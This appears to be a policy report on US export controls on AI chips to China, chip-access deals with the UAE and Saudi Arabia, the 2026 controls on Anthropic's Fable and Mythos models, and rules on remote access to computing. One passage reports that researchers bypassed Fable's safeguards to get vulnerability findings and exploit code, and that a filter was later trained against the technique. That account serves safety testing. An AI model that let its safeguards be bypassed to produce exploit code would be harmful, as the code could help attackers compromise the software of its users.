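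This worry had some basis. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but exchanges data quickly with memory and other chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that Nellis and Freifeld quote, argued that Tencent had put H20s into a data centre where a large model was trained, and that this probably broke the 2022 rules. The risk had also arguably grown since Nvidia launched the chip. DeepSeek's success had led Chinese companies to order more H20s, and the new reasoning models did more of their computation during inference, where the H20 performs well.

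In July the administration promised to grant licences for the H20 after all, according to a Tom's Hardware article reposted on SoylentNews. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the administration had made the sales part of its deal with China on rare earth magnets. He also argued that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers using American technology.

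The H20 had the same memory and connections in July as in April, and the administration announced no new safeguard against its use in supercomputers. Lutnick's argument about American technology would have applied just as well in April. But the pressure to lift the ban had grown. China had begun requiring export licences for seven rare earths that April, and manufacturers abroad were running short of magnets. Officials may have been right to reverse a mistaken ban, but they did not defend the reversal by saying that the supercomputer risk had been overstated.

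### Charging for permission

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling Nvidia's H20 chip and AMD's comparable MI308 in China. President Trump said that he had asked for 20 per cent and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had bargained him down. The payment did not reduce the stated risk that the chips would be used in supercomputers.

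The revenue share was also legally doubtful. The US Constitution forbids any tax or duty on goods "exported from any State". In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a harbour charge on exports because it was based on the value of the cargo rather than on exporters' use of the harbour. A share of revenue is also based on value. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the chip controls, also forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with a licence application.

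The government had two possible defences. The first was that TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so a chip that went straight to China was arguably never exported from an American state. That might answer the constitutional objection but not the statutory one. The second was that the companies had agreed to pay, although they had little choice if agreeing was the only way to get a licence. The courts had little opportunity to decide, because the companies best placed to sue wanted the licences. Nvidia told investors late that August that the government had not yet published a regulation requiring the payment. It later reported H20 sales of only about $50 million for the three months to late October, 15 per cent of which would be $7.5 million.

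The charge on the H200 took a different legal form. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra. In January the administration turned the fee into an import tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that the easier licensing terms cover only chips exported from the United States after testing by a laboratory there. The government still presumes it will refuse a licence for the same chip shipped from anywhere else. Nvidia therefore has to bring H200s from Taiwan to the United States and pay the tariff before sending them to China.

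This route avoids an explicit tax on exports. A court might still question whether a chip that enters the country only to leave again is the kind of import the 1962 law was meant to restrict, especially since the tariff exempts chips for American data centres. The Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency-powers tariffs in February 2026, but those were imposed under a different law.

Routing the chips through American territory also gave Beijing a reason to refuse them. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) reports that Chinese officials worried that chips sent this way might have hidden vulnerabilities.

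### Rare earths and the Busan truce

The Entity List had long covered only the organisations it named, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. This was a sensible way to address a known gap, regardless of the negotiations.

Ten days later China announced much wider controls on rare earths. They covered goods in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the value (Tom's Hardware, *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*, 2025). The United States has long claimed similar authority over foreign goods with American content, though usually only when that content exceeds 25 per cent of their value. China also restricted lithium battery technology and some industrial diamonds. The timing suggests that China was responding to the rule on subsidiaries,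 though officials must have started preparing such elaborate measures earlier. Trump threatened to add a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and to ban exports of critical software.

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States suspended the rule on subsidiaries for a year, and China suspended its October controls for the same period. In November China also suspended a ban on sending the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. It had imposed the ban in December 2024, after the Biden administration tightened chip controls. China also promised to buy American farm products, including 25 million tonnes of soybeans.

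The September rule addressed the risk that subsidiaries would pass goods to their listed parents. That risk was unchanged in November, and suspending the rule reopened the route. The administration could argue, as with the chip-design software that July, that it had traded one security interest for another, since arms manufacturers need rare earths, but this argument is harder to make for the soybeans.

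### The H200 opening

The Bureau of Industry and Security put Trump's December announcement into effect on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The October 2023 limits did not cover memory bandwidth.

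The rule names two chips as examples, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. By AMD's figures, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Officials seem to have set the rule's limit to fit existing chips, whereas engineers had designed the H20 to fit under an earlier limit.

To have an application considered on these terms, an exporter must certify, among other things, that:

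- the sales will not delay any order from a customer in the United States or take factory capacity away from chips for American users;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that barred organisations cannot use the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample of the chips before export.

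*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that these terms would let Chinese companies buy almost a million H200s. ChinaTalk estimated that those companies had access to computing power equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s, so a million H200s would have increased it by more than a third.

The H200 had arguably become less dangerous to sell, because Nvidia's B300 already had 3.54 times its TPP and a chip that lags behind the best gives a rival less help in catching up. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, hinted at this argument when he said that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". But in the rule itself, BIS justified the change as necessary to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. It did not explain how the sales would do so, or say that the risk had fallen. Trump's reasons, quoted in ArentFox Schiff's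 *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, were jobs, manufacturing and benefits to taxpayers.

The terms are inconsistent with a judgement that H200s are safe for China to have. A Chinese company that wants to use the chip in a Malaysian data centre still faces a presumption of denial, although American officials could inspect it more easily there than in China. Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can reliably track the chips once they reach China, where buyers can redirect them or hide behind shell companies. The conditions on American supply are much easier to verify, but they do more to protect American customers from shortages than to reduce the risks from Chinese AI.

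The H200 offer was less clearly a concession to Beijing. It came about six weeks after the Busan summit, where the two leaders had discussed chip purchases. But Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* also links the new policy to months of lobbying by Huang, and the tariff gave Washington its own financial interest. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, was already saying that China was rejecting the chip.

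By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but the companies held off because of guidance from their own government. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in the quarter ending 25 October, just before it stopped shipping them. If the tariff applied to the full sale price of all these chips, it would have raised about $600 million, three times the BIS budget of June 2025.

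### Three summits and an extended truce

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists the results of the first two meetings. The governments set up bodies to discuss trade and investment, began work on tariff cuts covering $30 billion of goods, and agreed to communicate better about AI risks. They also extended the trade truce from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that China was keeping its promise on soybeans but falling short on other farm products (ChinaTechNews, *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026).

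None of these agreements formally covered chip controls, but the controls still affected the talks. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit understanding in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept critical minerals flowing. Washington also reportedly delayed blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies. If officials had already concluded that these companies were a security risk, delaying for the sake of the truce left that risk in place. However, listings can also stall because American agencies disagree.

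On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Beijing could have retaliated by letting its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony end on 27 November, but on 24 November it extended the suspension for two months.

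One explanation is that Beijing had too much to lose from reimposing the ban, which could have ended the truce and strengthened American officials who wanted tighter controls. In a syndicated article carried by NDTV, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that China needed to stop a spiral of export controls and that Trump was its best option for doing so. China also had other ways to respond. On 30 November it announced export licences for some robots and their components. Restrictions on some AI and biotechnology products are expected to follow, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German market report.

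China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October, a month before the American rule, so the proposal cannot have been a response to that rule. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft includes technologies for models, agents and computing clusters. It would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not using Chinese models through a website or app, and it exempts technology that is already public. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Because the list is still a draft, Beijing can narrow or drop it in later talks.

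| Chinese control | Announced | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on sending goods with military uses to American military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Wider controls on rare earths, batteries and industrial diamonds | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
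| Controls on 23 AI technologies | October 2026 | Draft, but exporters must register in advance |
| Licences for some robots and components | November 2026 | Due to start on 29 December 2026 |

China's suspended controls raise the same doubts as the American ones. Beijing justified its minerals ban on security grounds, but nothing suggests that gallium became less useful to American arms manufacturers when the truce began. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes a researcher at a Chinese trade institute who called the latest extension "continued goodwill". China never suspended its ban on sales to American military users, the part of the controls with the clearest security purpose.

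### How a price changes a control

After a government has traded one control away, other countries and companies have to guess which one it will trade next. They also have more reason to doubt that it ever believed its own security argument. China's complaints are weak evidence of this, since Chinese officials had accused Washington of abusing national security long before 2025. The contradictions within the American government are stronger evidence. On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department made public Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into the smuggling of chips including H200s. The same day, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China. Selling the chips without a licence remained a crime, but a Malaysian official asked to help stop such shipments could reasonably doubt that they were dangerous.

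Bargaining also makes retaliation more attractive. Suppose, hypothetically, that a ban on mineral exports would cost China $1 billion and that getting an American control lifted would be worth $5 billion to it. If Washington never trades its controls, China simply loses the $1 billion. If the chance that Washington will trade is greater than one in five, China can expect a net gain. Each successful exchange gives Beijing reason to raise its estimate of that chance. The prospect of a trade can also tempt both governments to adopt controls they do not need so that they have something to give up later.

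The events of 2025 fit this account well. China restricted rare earth exports in April, and by July Washington had allowed exports of the H20 chip and dropped its controls on chip-design software. China tightened its restrictions in October, and Washington suspended the rule on subsidiaries. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) credits Beijing's export controls with helping to make Washington back down in that year's trade war. November 2026 fits less well, because Washington tightened a control that mattered a great deal to China, yet Beijing continued to allow mineral exports. Beijing may have held back because it had also gained from the truce and didn't want to lose those gains.

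The uncertainty also gives companies good reason to spend money on influencing the next decision. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on H20 stock and orders after the April ban. It later wound down production of the H200, restarted it in March 2026 after winning Chinese orders, and stopped shipments in November. Seattle Chinese Times' *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Nvidia consulted Alibaba and ByteDance about the proposed licence terms for the H200. Nobody has established whether their views affected the final rule, but the companies it was meant to restrict had a chance to comment on it through Nvidia.

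Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also argues that Washington's reversals make planning deeply uncertain for countries in the supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. The Dutch government has particular reason to be wary. The United States wants it to stop ASML from servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories, at a permanent cost to the company, yet has itself licensed H200 sales and collected a tariff on them. If the Dutch agreed and Washington later traded away its matching restrictions, ASML would have lost the business for nothing.

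Some members of Congress have responded by trying to take decisions about export controls away from the president, as the MATCH Act would do for chipmaking equipment. That would also rule out using the controls in a worthwhile exchange.

### The case for trading controls

Congress authorised export controls for foreign policy as well as national security, and the United States has never reserved them for narrow military purposes. A president who faces economic coercion needs some way to respond. In 2025 China produced 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, according to US Geological Survey estimates. If Washington had refused to negotiate over any chip control, it would have had fewer ways to restore supplies that its own arms manufacturers needed.

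This is a strong argument for leverage but a weaker one for using security controls to get it, because tariffs can serve the same purpose and a government can raise or lower them without casting doubt on what it has said about danger. The administration used tariffs heavily in 2025, but its position weakened when the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs. The ruling may have made the chip controls more useful in negotiations. In November 2026 Washington proposed a new 20 per cent tariff on many Chinese goods under a different law, to start no earlier than February 2027. Fakti.bg's *New US Tariffs Threaten Truce with China* (2026), summarising The Wall Street Journal, reports that the rate could rise to 40 per cent if talks fail.

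Nvidia argues that the sales themselves benefit the United States. Huang told members of Congress in December 2026 that American companies should compete in China within limits set for national security, because a complete ban would give Huawei and others an opening. On this view, Chinese companies that build on Nvidia's chips and software will remain dependent on the United States. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) notes that Huang and Nvidia have a financial interest in access to the market. It also quotes a January 2026 blog post by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who argued that China will develop its own chips anyway and that sales only help it in the meantime.

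Some evidence supports Huang's argument. Chinese developers still train their leading models on Nvidia chips, and the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November suggest that companies would buy many more if Beijing let them. But his argument holds only if Beijing cooperates, and Beijing did not. Tang and Tran cite reports that Chinese officials approved some imports only if the buyer also bought a minimum amount of Chinese hardware. They conclude that the H200 policy does not appear to have changed China's push for its own chips, and that the imports may be a stopgap until Chinese factories can produce more. Earlier sales did not end that push either. China adopted its plan for world leadership in semiconductors in 2014, when its companies could freely buy Nvidia's best products.

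Dependence also gives Washington leverage only if it might cut off supplies, and each cut-off gives buyers a reason to become less dependent. The H20 ban gave Chinese buyers an especially strong reason, because Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with American law and they learned within a few days that a compliant chip could still be cut off.

The remaining defence is that China's concessions were worth having. The suspension of the minerals ban was clearly valuable, because the ban predated the 2025 trade war and the United States regained access to minerals it had been without for almost a year. Suspending the October controls was worth less, since it only removed a threat China had created three weeks before the summit. Both suspensions are temporary, but they give manufacturers time to build up stocks and find other suppliers.

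Rare earth magnet shipments were more disappointing for Washington. *US-China-Handelsfrieden* (2026), another German market report, relays figures from the Critical Minerals Journal showing that China exported a record 41,892 tonnes of magnets from January to August 2026. Only 9.6 per cent, or about 4,000 tonnes, went to the United States, the lowest share in the series. American officials complained that deliveries were slower and smaller than they had expected. China may have been holding magnets back, but weaker American demand for Chinese magnets may also have contributed. US arms manufacturers are barred from using magnets made in China from 1 January 2027, and some had probably changed suppliers already.

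The US concessions are harder to measure. Few H200s had reached the mainland by November 2026, mainly because Beijing refused most of them, so allowing their sale had done little harm to US security. Suspending the rule on subsidiaries may have done more. For at least a year, companies owned by listed firms could again buy goods that their owners could not, and no public count exists of what they bought.

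## Chip access as leverage over partner countries, 2025–2026

Washington also bargained with friendly governments. These buyers can usually expect to get some chips, so negotiations cover how many, how soon and on what terms, whereas with China the main question was whether Nvidia could sell its better chips at all. In 2025, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia accepted security conditions to get chips for which they had no equally good alternative. In June 2026, Washington cut off foreign users of two American AI models, and several partners began asking how far they could rely on American technology.

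### How permission becomes influence

Chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon provided 96 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. Nvidia's chips alone provided 67 per cent. Huawei, the main alternative, is far behind.

A licence lets American officials attach conditions to a sale and withdraw permission for later ones. A quota means the buyer must ask again to get more chips. Officials can also ask for things that have little to do with the chips, such as investment in the United States. If an American cloud company owns the data centre, the host country has computing power on its soil but must rent it from a firm subject to American law.

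Bargaining usually continues after the first approval. The UAE announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use 5 gigawatts, enough for 2.5 million chips, assuming each needs 2 kilowatts including its share of the servers and cooling. The US approved 35,000 chips in its first approval, in November 2025.

### The Gulf agreements

President Trump signed a series of AI infrastructure agreements on a visit to the Gulf in May 2025, an approach that the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls "Compute Diplomacy". Approval for the chips took until 19 November, when the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. If each GB300 counts as one B300, that is about 1.96 billion TPP per company,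 two and a half times what the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a whole country buy under ordinary licences in three years.

Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not list. *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* (Hawkins) reports that people familiar with the approvals would not describe them either. G42 (2025) welcomed the decision as a sign of trust and of a shared commitment to secure infrastructure. Because the terms are not public, outsiders cannot tell what G42 promised about matters such as inspections or renting its chips to Chinese customers.

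Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a critical Chinese account, reports that as part of the bargain the UAE agreed to remove Huawei equipment and pledged about $1.4 trillion for American energy and AI projects over ten years. Only the first is a security measure. The investment would average $140 billion a year and remains a pledge. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), the Emirati ambassador presented investments in American data centres, chip factories and critical minerals as part of his country's long-term strategy.

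In July 2026 BIS stopped requiring Emirati government agencies and two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42, to have a licence to import advanced AI chips, under the rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, have the same exemption for their data centres in the UAE, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026).

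Other Emirati companies still need a licence, and the exemption applies only if every end user of the chips is on the approved list. BIS also kept its separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users. The rule gives trusted buyers easy access without opening the whole country to resellers, which would have been risky in a trading hub like Dubai.

G42 and Core42 must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status. BIS did not explain what this involves. It could mean moving a headquarters, accepting an American parent or changing shareholders. Bringing the firms under American jurisdiction might make them easier to investigate, but it would also move valuable businesses to the United States.

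BIS justified the rule partly by citing the UAE's trade controls and the American export control officer stationed there, who works with local authorities to stop diversion. It also cited Emirati military help against Iran and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. Only the trade controls and the officer's work bear on the risk that the chips will be diverted.

Some members of Congress also suspect a private motive. An Abu Dhabi investment company bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, in a $500 million deal. Democrats have questioned whether the deal influenced the chip approvals. Before they won Congress in the November elections, they said they would investigate if they won.

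Saudi Arabia started with the same chip access as the UAE but had narrower access by October 2026. It still relied on a licence, which Washington can revoke for a particular product or user. June Park, a political economist who spoke to EnterpriseAM, attributes the gap partly to the UAE's closer defence ties and its more visible cooperation on export controls. Huawei's cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia since September 2023, but Washington has not publicly cited this as a reason for the gap.

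The Gulf has far less computing capacity than these agreements suggest. In August 2026, two 100-megawatt buildings at the Abu Dhabi site were enclosed and equipment was being installed. The developer expected to hand over this first 200 megawatts by the end of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). That is 4 per cent of the planned total. The whole Middle East had about 1 gigawatt of data centres of all kinds in operation, 2.2 gigawatts under construction and another 12 gigawatts planned.

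War has also changed the plans. Drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and six months later Amazon said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of its Emirati zones. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the UAE will replace the single Abu Dhabi campus with smaller, hardened sites after Iran named the campus as a target.

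### Export packages and Pax Silica

In early 2026 BIS drafted a rule that would have extended terms similar to the Emirati deal's to buyers worldwide. According to Fudan University, which relied on press reports, orders of fewer than 1,000 GB300s would have faced the lightest requirements, and larger orders would have needed advance approval. If a single buyer wanted more than 200,000, its government would have had to give security assurances and the buyer to make "matching investment" in American AI.

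Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, thought the draft could help prevent diversion but objected that worldwide licensing looked like a way to gain leverage over allies. A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect the president's views, and the administration withdrew it by 13 March. The draft is still good evidence that some officials wanted to make investment a formal condition of access.

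Three days later the Commerce Department invited American companies to form groups and propose complete AI packages for export. This was the main call for proposals under the American AI Exports Program, which followed from a July 2025 executive order. A package covers chips, data storage, AI models, cybersecurity and applications. A "pre-set" group must offer all of these on a continuing basis, while an "on-demand" group forms for one deal and supplies only what that deal requires. Companies had 90 days from 1 April to apply. The commerce secretary selects the groups in consultation with other departments, including State and Energy.

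The program gives Washington influence by making American technology convenient. A government that buys chips, models and security software together has fewer suppliers to manage and may get better security than it could have arranged itself. It will also find it harder to replace any one part later.

Pax Silica, another American initiative, is a declaration by 24 governments on making AI supply chains secure and resilient. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, notes that it includes "efforts to partner on strategic stacks", meaning combinations of chips, software and other layers of AI technology. Membership could help countries coordinate their controls, but members have obtained chips through separate deals. For example, BIS based the UAE's licence-free access on a May 2025 agreement between the US and the UAE.

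### Eighteen days of controls on Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. A change in US policy can cut off access to a model run by an American company the same day, while chips already in a foreign data centre keep working.

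Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

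Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes that the technique revealed anything dangerous. The company found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. If so, blocking foreigners from Fable could not have kept this ability from China. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models it tested, so others could check. The government's best argument is that a more serious bypass of Fable's safeguards could have given anyone with an account the abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic itself considers better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people.

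The order's legal basis was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the order cited a regulation on military intelligence users from a specific set of countries, yet applied to all foreign nationals. The order also treated use of a model as an export, although users receive only answers, not the model's weights or source code, and BIS had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. American rules do not count giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out its source code. This weakens the government's possible reply that access to a model is an export because it makes distillation possible.

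In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick what facts the order was based on, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and what standard the department would apply to other developers. Kessler later confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and said no such review was required.

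The US government let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again on 26 June, after finding Anthropic's safeguards against diversion adequate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* notes. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse and computing power for joint research.

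This is a weak example of geopolitical misuse, because officials gave a security reason and the concessions came from Anthropic rather than foreign governments. But Kessler told Congress that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary review process. Foreign governments could draw a similar lesson about their own access.

### The search for alternatives

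The European Commission responded that emergency measures should "not be discriminatory against partners" and that Europe needed more technological independence. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that in France, Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella, from rival parties, both joined the calls for independence. President Macron also looked for a quicker solution. At the G7 summit on 17 June, he discussed letting "trusted partners" use the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

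European researchers disagree about whether Europe should build its own models or negotiate access to American ones. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin argues that Europe must build and run its own capable models because American ones can become unavailable at any time. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe could compete with Fable or Mythos. He would instead secure access through contracts linked to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

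Röttger's doubts are easy to understand given how little computing power Europe has. Dada's *How Europe must respond to America’s AI warning shot* puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute at 5 per cent and America's at more than 75 per cent. She proposes raising Europe's share to 20 per cent within five years, which would take tens of gigawatts of new capacity. The proposal is unfunded, and she expects American companies to build much of the capacity in exchange for guaranteed access to their models.

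The European Union plans to set rules as well as build capacity. In June 2026 the Commission presented a Technological Sovereignty Package, which must have been in preparation well before the Anthropic order. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would grade cloud and AI systems on four levels of sovereignty and security, to ensure that no supplier has a "kill switch" over sensitive public services. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* predicts that many of the provisions will take effect only after Trump has left office.

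Elsewhere, governments are paying for domestic AI on a smaller scale. Kerry counts about 135 publicly funded projects in some 46 countries, though the count does not show their computing capacity. These projects would protect a country from losing access to a foreign model, but many will presumably run on Nvidia chips, so the country could still lose its next shipment of hardware.

Partner countries can also turn to Chinese technology. After the Anthropic order, Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the Indian software company Zoho, urged his government to promote smaller open models, both Indian and Chinese (The Indian Express, *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order*, 2026). Anyone who has downloaded such a model can keep running it regardless of what the US or Chinese government decides. Chinese chips are a less practical substitute for now, because Huawei makes too few even to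 meet demand in China.

Many European companies still prefer American suppliers. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* cites an EU finding that the bloc depends on non-EU providers for over 80 per cent of its key digital products, services and infrastructure. The French defence company Thales and Spain's Telefónica both signed cloud partnerships with Google in May 2026. Those deals came before the Anthropic order, so they are not evidence of how companies reacted to it, but they suggest that performance and convenience matter a great deal to European buyers.

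### Do the conditions keep partners in or drive them away?

Conditions on chip sales can help with a problem that ordinary export controls leave unsolved, which is keeping track of chips after they are sold. A buyer that must report regularly and wants more chips has a reason to track those it already has. Suppose a company secretly resells 1,000 chips to China at twice what it paid, gaining the price of 1,000 chips. If the authorities find out, it loses the right to buy 35,000 more, each of which would have earned it a profit of a tenth of its price. That loss equals the price of 3,500 chips, so reselling pays only if the chance of discovery is below about 29 per cent.

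These numbers are invented, but they show why the security terms matter. At the detection rate of about a quarter that Epoch AI assumed for smuggling, the threat of losing future supplies would not quite be enough to deter it. Inspections and reporting could make the threat sufficient by raising the chance of discovery, but a promise to invest in American power stations would not.

Commercial and political demands can also weaken the controls by making partners less willing to cooperate. Dada wants a coalition of middle powers to negotiate with Washington over access to AI. Its bargaining assets would include the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean technology that American controls on China depend on. Even without building a rival to Nvidia, a partner can weaken the controls by declining to match the next American restriction.

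There is still no strong evidence that partners will leave. Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance in 2013, sees a similar loss of trust now. After the revelations, the EU's highest court twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, but European customers kept using American cloud companies. That precedent suggests partners are more likely to spend years in legal disputes and diversify gradually than to break away suddenly. It may understate the risk, though, because Europeans lost the service itself in June 2026, whereas in 2013 they feared that Washington would read their data.

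Washington could reduce that risk by publishing its security conditions and applying the same ones to every partner. Governments would then know how to keep their access and could see that a refusal was about diversion, not money. The July rule for the UAE partly does this by listing the approved buyers and describing how others can apply. But the security requirements for G42 and Humain remain secret, while the UAE's investment pledge is public.

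## Rented computing abroad and the rule of November 2026

A data centre in a partner country can keep every chip it buys and still supply China with computing power by renting the chips out over a network. Chinese companies got roughly a fifth of their AI computing power this way in late 2026. The Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November 2026 that extended American chip controls to these rentals, after other proposals had stalled for several years.

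### Why Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

Since November 2023, any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has needed an American licence to buy advanced chips, even for use in another country. BIS repeated this in guidance on 31 May 2026 (Tolomia, 2026). A Malaysian subsidiary of Alibaba therefore needed a licence to buy a single H100, but it could rent a thousand of them from a Malaysian company without a licence.

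BIS first advised in January 2009 that renting out computing capacity is not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. It treated software similarly, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A foreigner could run a program on an American server without this counting as an export, as long as they could not download the program or obtain its code.

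BIS later qualified this. In May 2025 it warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trained models for Chinese companies could be a sign of prohibited weapons or military-intelligence use (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025)). The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training. In the November 2026 rule, BIS declared that its existing controls had always covered chips supplied on behalf of a Chinese company, including when that company was the main remote user. It told violators to report themselves. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that "main" means more than half of the data centre's computing power. On this reading, a Chinese company that leased a whole data centre may have been breaking the rules for years, while one that used 40 per cent of it was not.

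### The growth of data centres in Southeast Asia

Wong reports in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* that Malaysia has attracted billions of dollars of data-centre investment from companies such as Microsoft, Google and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Shipments of AI chips to the country surged in the first half of 2025.

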